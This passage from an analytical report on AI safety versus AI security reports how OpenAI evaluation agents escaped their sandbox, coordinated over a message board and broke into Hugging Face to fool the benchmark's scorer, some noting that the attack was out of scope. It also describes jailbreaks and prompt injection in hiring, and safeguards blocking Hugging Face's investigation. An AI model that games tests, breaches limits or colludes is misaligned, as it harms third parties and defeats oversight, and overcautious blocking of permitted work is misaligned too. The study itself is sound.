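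Ngo thinks that, for governments, an actor's size and position matter more than whether it is human. With biological weapons, for example, releasing powerful models openly seems dangerous if the main worry is terrorists, but it might help the defenders if the main worry is states, which will have such models anyway. Similarly, a misaligned model on a single server is a different problem from one that a company has given to a million users or one that a major military relies on.

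He would replace the distinction with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to gain power by illegitimate means. Either the people or the AI systems may be in charge, and it may be unclear which. He says those trying to stop the coalition usually don't need to find out.

Shah and colleagues also sort risks by their remedies but conclude the opposite, that the measures for handling bad human actors "vary significantly" from those for bad AI actors. They are more convincing on what happens after detection. If a user is misusing an aligned model, the developer can close the account and rely on the model to refuse the next person who tries. If the model itself is misaligned, everyone else is still using it after the account is closed, and its refusals may give no protection. Ngo is more convincing on detection and containment, because a defender sees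 harmful actions before knowing their source.

His proposal also keeps more of the old criterion than it seems to, because a coalition that "attempts" to gain power is still an adversary, even if its membership is uncertain. The proposal covers only part of the subject, since Maria's former partner wants her address, not power.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an "attacker" and says the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, but supposed that they ran on either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available one without restrictions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as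 one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". It had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents got past these barriers and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to.

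The best evidence about what the agents sought comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three work with METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

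Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among these. The agents found a way to produce the answers that the benchmark's automatic scorer required, but they believed that it would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden method. They went to Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't included a transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

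Wijk and colleagues had the transcripts of 100 agents classified by motive, all from the hour when most agents joined the attack. Ninety-seven agents were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining shared equipment or passwords. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or earlier records. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on solutions, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding them online. In both accounts, the agents broke in to get a better score.

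Wijk and colleagues checked samples of the transcripts for whether the agents knew what they were doing, and found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part because the activity was malicious. Another noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Early reports had suggested that the agents hardly knew what they were doing. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that they might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That would make the intrusion a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, but the transcripts are evidence against it.

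The attack fits Shah and colleagues' description of misalignment. Although hundreds of agents were involved, it was probably not a structural risk, because about 95% of them were copies of one research model, and changing that model might have prevented the attack. It fits Ngo's definition of a misaligned coalition less well, because the agents collected passwords and took control of machines mostly to get a passing mark.

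The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. The analysing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered some of the attackers, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

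The agents' conduct is firmer evidence. When Hugging Face's defences turned some of them away as bots, they looked for other ways in. They behaved like Maria's former partner, not the neighbour with the parcel. They chose their actions to get into systems they had no right to enter. Whatever they wanted there, that made them adversaries by the definition used here, and it made this a security problem for Hugging Face.

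OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. This is compatible with Hugging Face's account, because "unintended" refers to OpenAI's intentions and "attack" to the agents' actions. The title of Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, combines the two ideas. OpenAI has an obvious interest in stressing that no person meant harm, but it doesn't present the event as a mere accident. Its technical report calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization", and CyberScoop reports that the company considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

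The two companies also had different things to repair. Hugging Face needed to keep intruders out, so it fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. OpenAI needed models that stay within their instructions, so besides strengthening its barriers, it planned to change training and monitor more closely what models write as they reason. Hugging Face continued to call the event an intrusion as it learned more about the motive. In its later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company concludes that the agent was trying "to cheat the evaluation".

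The timing supports Ngo's point about containment. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI worked out that they were probably its own. According to Willison, OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed passwords and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had shut the agents out without knowing who or what was in charge of them, though only OpenAI could retrain the model.

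When Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the records of the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead used a freely available model on their own machines.

A failure is also a security problem if someone can be expected to seek it, so it matters how much warning OpenAI had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs. OpenAI's account begins in May, when agents in training left each other messages, reached the internet without permission and used Hugging Face passwords that other people had exposed. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were misusing an internal service, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.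 In early July the service failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

These events gave good reason to expect that agents with impossible tasks would search for a way out of the test environment, although the pattern is easier to see in hindsight and the events didn't show that agents would break into another company. OpenAI should have designed its barriers to withstand such a search, as it would have for a human intruder.

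In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test. That is a large average improvement, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If safeguards reduced the chance that an agent would break out from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a test with 10,000 independent agents would still have a 63% chance of at least one breakout. The agents in July were also not independent. One found a way into Hugging Face's systems and shared it, and within hours more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board had joined in.

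## How laws, standards and funders draw the line

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face and OpenAI could each describe the event in its own terms and repair its own systems. Lawmakers and funders have less freedom because they must decide in advance which failures a company has to prevent or which research a grant will pay for. Several have based that decision on whether an adversary is present, but their wording settles only some of the disputed cases.

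### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. A system must also withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, according to paragraph 5, which also names data poisoning and adversarial examples.

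Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraphs 4 and 5 as separating unintentional causes from intentional ones. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications. If the model loses half the text of CVs in an unusual format, the problem falls under paragraph 4. If an applicant hides an instruction in his CV telling the model to rank him first, which the employer never authorised him to do, the problem falls under paragraph 5.

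Now suppose the model's developer has trained it to refuse to sort applicants by age. A recruiter with a valid login wants only people under 35, so she rewords her request until the model complies. This is a jailbreak, and she is an adversary by the definition used here, but it is unclear whether she is an "unauthorised third party". She works for the employer and has permission to use the system, but that permission doesn't extend to getting round the rule about age, and to the developer she is an outsider. Her request also fits one of the attacks that paragraph 5 lists, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", regardless of who typed it.

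Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but they don't say whether an authorised user can be a third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness in Article 15 as covering deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to get round a system's safeguards. That reading clearly includes the recruiter, but it puts her under robustness, the heading the Act uses for errors and faults.

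Under Article 42 of the Act, a system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A developer could therefore rely on such a certificate for jailbreaks only if they count as a cybersecurity matter. They seem to fit better under that heading, because paragraph 5 of Article 15 calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. A developer needs these measures against someone who keeps rewording a request, since a backup copy of the model would be vulnerable to the same wording.

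Paragraph 5 isn't strictly limited to intentional causes either, because its list of things to guard against ends with "model flaws", which need no attacker. Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage a system, and so includes accidents.

Standards bodies still have to turn "appropriate level" into something a company can test. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are still not specific enough, and that it is unclear how much detail the standards will add. For badly formatted CVs, a standard could set a maximum error rate on a test set. For hidden instructions, it would also have to specify how much effort testers must put into attacking the system, because a weak defence can look strong after a brief attack.

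Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act sets no robustness requirement for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most capable ones must protect them against theft and other attacks and test them adversarially, but the duty to withstand ordinary errors and faults begins only when someone builds the model into a high-risk system.

None of the duties in Article 15 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems like the employer's, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which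 include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for products that already have their own EU safety laws.

### Two NIST documents, two meanings of robustness

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate items among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. The security concerns NIST names include adversarial examples, poisoning and the theft of models or data. Robustness comes under a third item, "valid and reliable", and means maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances".

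NIST defines safety by the kind of harm, whatever its cause. A crash caused by mud on a stop sign is a failure of robustness and safety, while one caused by a sticker designed to fool the car is a failure of security and safety. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, use "safety" for unintended harm. NIST's definition works well as a checklist because a manager can enter one incident under several headings without first working out whether anyone caused it. Resilience is harder to place, because NIST describes it as the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event, but includes it within security and extends it to both adversarial and unexpected use. NIST is revising the framework.

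NIST also publishes a catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which has the same title as the unrelated interview study mentioned earlier. The current edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, dates from March 2025. It excludes flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", so it covers the sticker example but not the mud example. Vassilev and colleagues say they take their concept of robustness from the framework, yet they use the word for a system's ability to withstand attacks. A buyer told that a product is "robust" in NIST's sense should therefore ask which document the seller means.

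The recruiter's case is clearer in the catalogue than in Article 15. The catalogue distinguishes direct prompting attacks, which come from the person using the model, from indirect prompt injection. Its index of attacks on generative models, which produce text or images, also has a category called "misuse violations", alongside breaches of availability, integrity and privacy. The index for predictive models, such as spam filters, has no such category, which makes sense because a spam filter does one job and offers its users little to misuse. The catalogue classifies attacks by what the attacker is trying to violate and what she can do, so the recruiter's login makes no difference.

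### Who pays for which research

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a programme on systems with machine-learning components that it ran with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF planned $20 million in funding over two years, in about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. It wanted systems that stay safe in extreme events and under "unknown unknowns", with rigorous evidence for any guarantee. It also stated that "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". NSF later announced an investment of $10.9 million under the programme.

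NSF excluded research on adversaries but allowed worst-case methods. It asked researchers to test systems on data from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments, and accepted mathematical proof as evidence. So a researcher could apply for money to search for the road scene that a car handles worst, but not to protect the car from people who make stickers to fool it, even if both projects used the same search program.

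The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, had already announced a programme on adversarial attacks in 2019, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It funded theory about why models are vulnerable, defences against attempts to deceive them, and ways to test those defences. DARPA used "robustness" to mean resistance to an adversary, while NSF listed it among its notions of safety, so a researcher who searched for grants by that word alone could have applied to the wrong programme.

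Funders have good reasons to divide the money this way. Reviewers can compare proposals more easily when they share a goal, and research on accidents doesn't have to compete with research on attacks, which makes better demonstrations. But the division puts work that belongs to both subjects at a disadvantage. Ford and colleagues, for example, found that errors in random noise and errors under attack are closely related, and applicants who wanted to follow this up would have to present their project as being about only one of them.

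Misaligned models are also hard to classify. NSF wanted to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", which would seem to include the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score. Those agents were also adversaries, however. NSF probably wrote the exclusion with outside attackers in mind, but a reviewer who applied it literally could have rejected research on one of the dangers the programme was meant to address.

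### The UK institute changes its name

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body,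 and that other government programmes dealt with bias.

The government uses "security" in a different sense from Article 15. In Article 15, the AI system is the attacker's target, but in most of the government's examples it is the attacker's tool. A fraudster who uses an unrestricted model to write convincing emails threatens his victims' security, but he hasn't made the model breach any requirement, so the model has no security problem in this report's sense.

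*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the same day by the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, makes the objection most directly relevant to the criterion. It argues that the institute would now deal only with harms that have "a clear perpetrator" and would neglect AI that malfunctions by itself in a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market. It compares this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It says US policymakers may copy the name as long as their own institute works on both kinds of risk.

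Other critics had different worries. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who feared that the AI Security Institute might turn to "a far narrower set of concerns and risks". Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, was concerned about armed forces using AI. She warned that the institute might do too little about the security of the models themselves, because superficial checks "under the banner of security" could approve models that attackers can break into or extract sensitive data from.

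The government partly answered the Center for AI Policy ten days later. A ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), accepts that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and calls the institute critical to dealing with this. That covers a model that acts against its developer's intentions, but it is less clear whether it covers a plain mistake, such as an agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The critics were right to ask who would look for such failures, though we can't tell from the institute's name or the statement what its staff went on to study.

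Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) notes that the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security".

### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

The nuclear industry has long used both "safety" and "security" and has separate rules for each, though the Center for AI Policy mentions nuclear power as a field where people speak of safety, because the equipment may be faulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "nuclear safety" for preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, and "nuclear security" for preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Governments agreed on a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material in 1980 and a separate Convention on Nuclear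 Safety in 1994.

The two fields also plan differently. Safety analysts estimate how often pumps and valves fail and what happens when several fail together. Security planners start from a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must withstand, including any help from insiders. This is a threat model, and the authorities have to revise it as attackers change.

Some protections serve both safety and security. A reactor's thick containment building holds in radioactive material after an accident and also shields the reactor from an assault. But a barrier that delays intruders can also delay staff responding to a fire, or trap them inside. Safety staff want to tell other plants about every near miss, while security staff want to withhold details that a saboteur could use. The IAEA's 2006 safety principles therefore call for safety and security measures to be designed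 together, so that neither compromises the other. In 2010, a group that advises the agency published a report on how plants should coordinate them.

AI developers already face both conflicts. Hugging Face's staff ran into the first when safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked their investigation of an attack. Anyone who discovers a jailbreak faces the second, because publishing it helps developers fix their models but also helps other users copy it.

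The comparison has limits, since a nuclear plant can fence off its reactor and check the background of everyone it lets in, whereas a public chatbot's attackers are among its customers. A plant can also often hire more guards without altering the reactor, but retraining a model to resist attacks changes it for everyone who uses it and may make it worse at ordinary work. Whoever is responsible for the model's accidental failures therefore needs to test it again before release.
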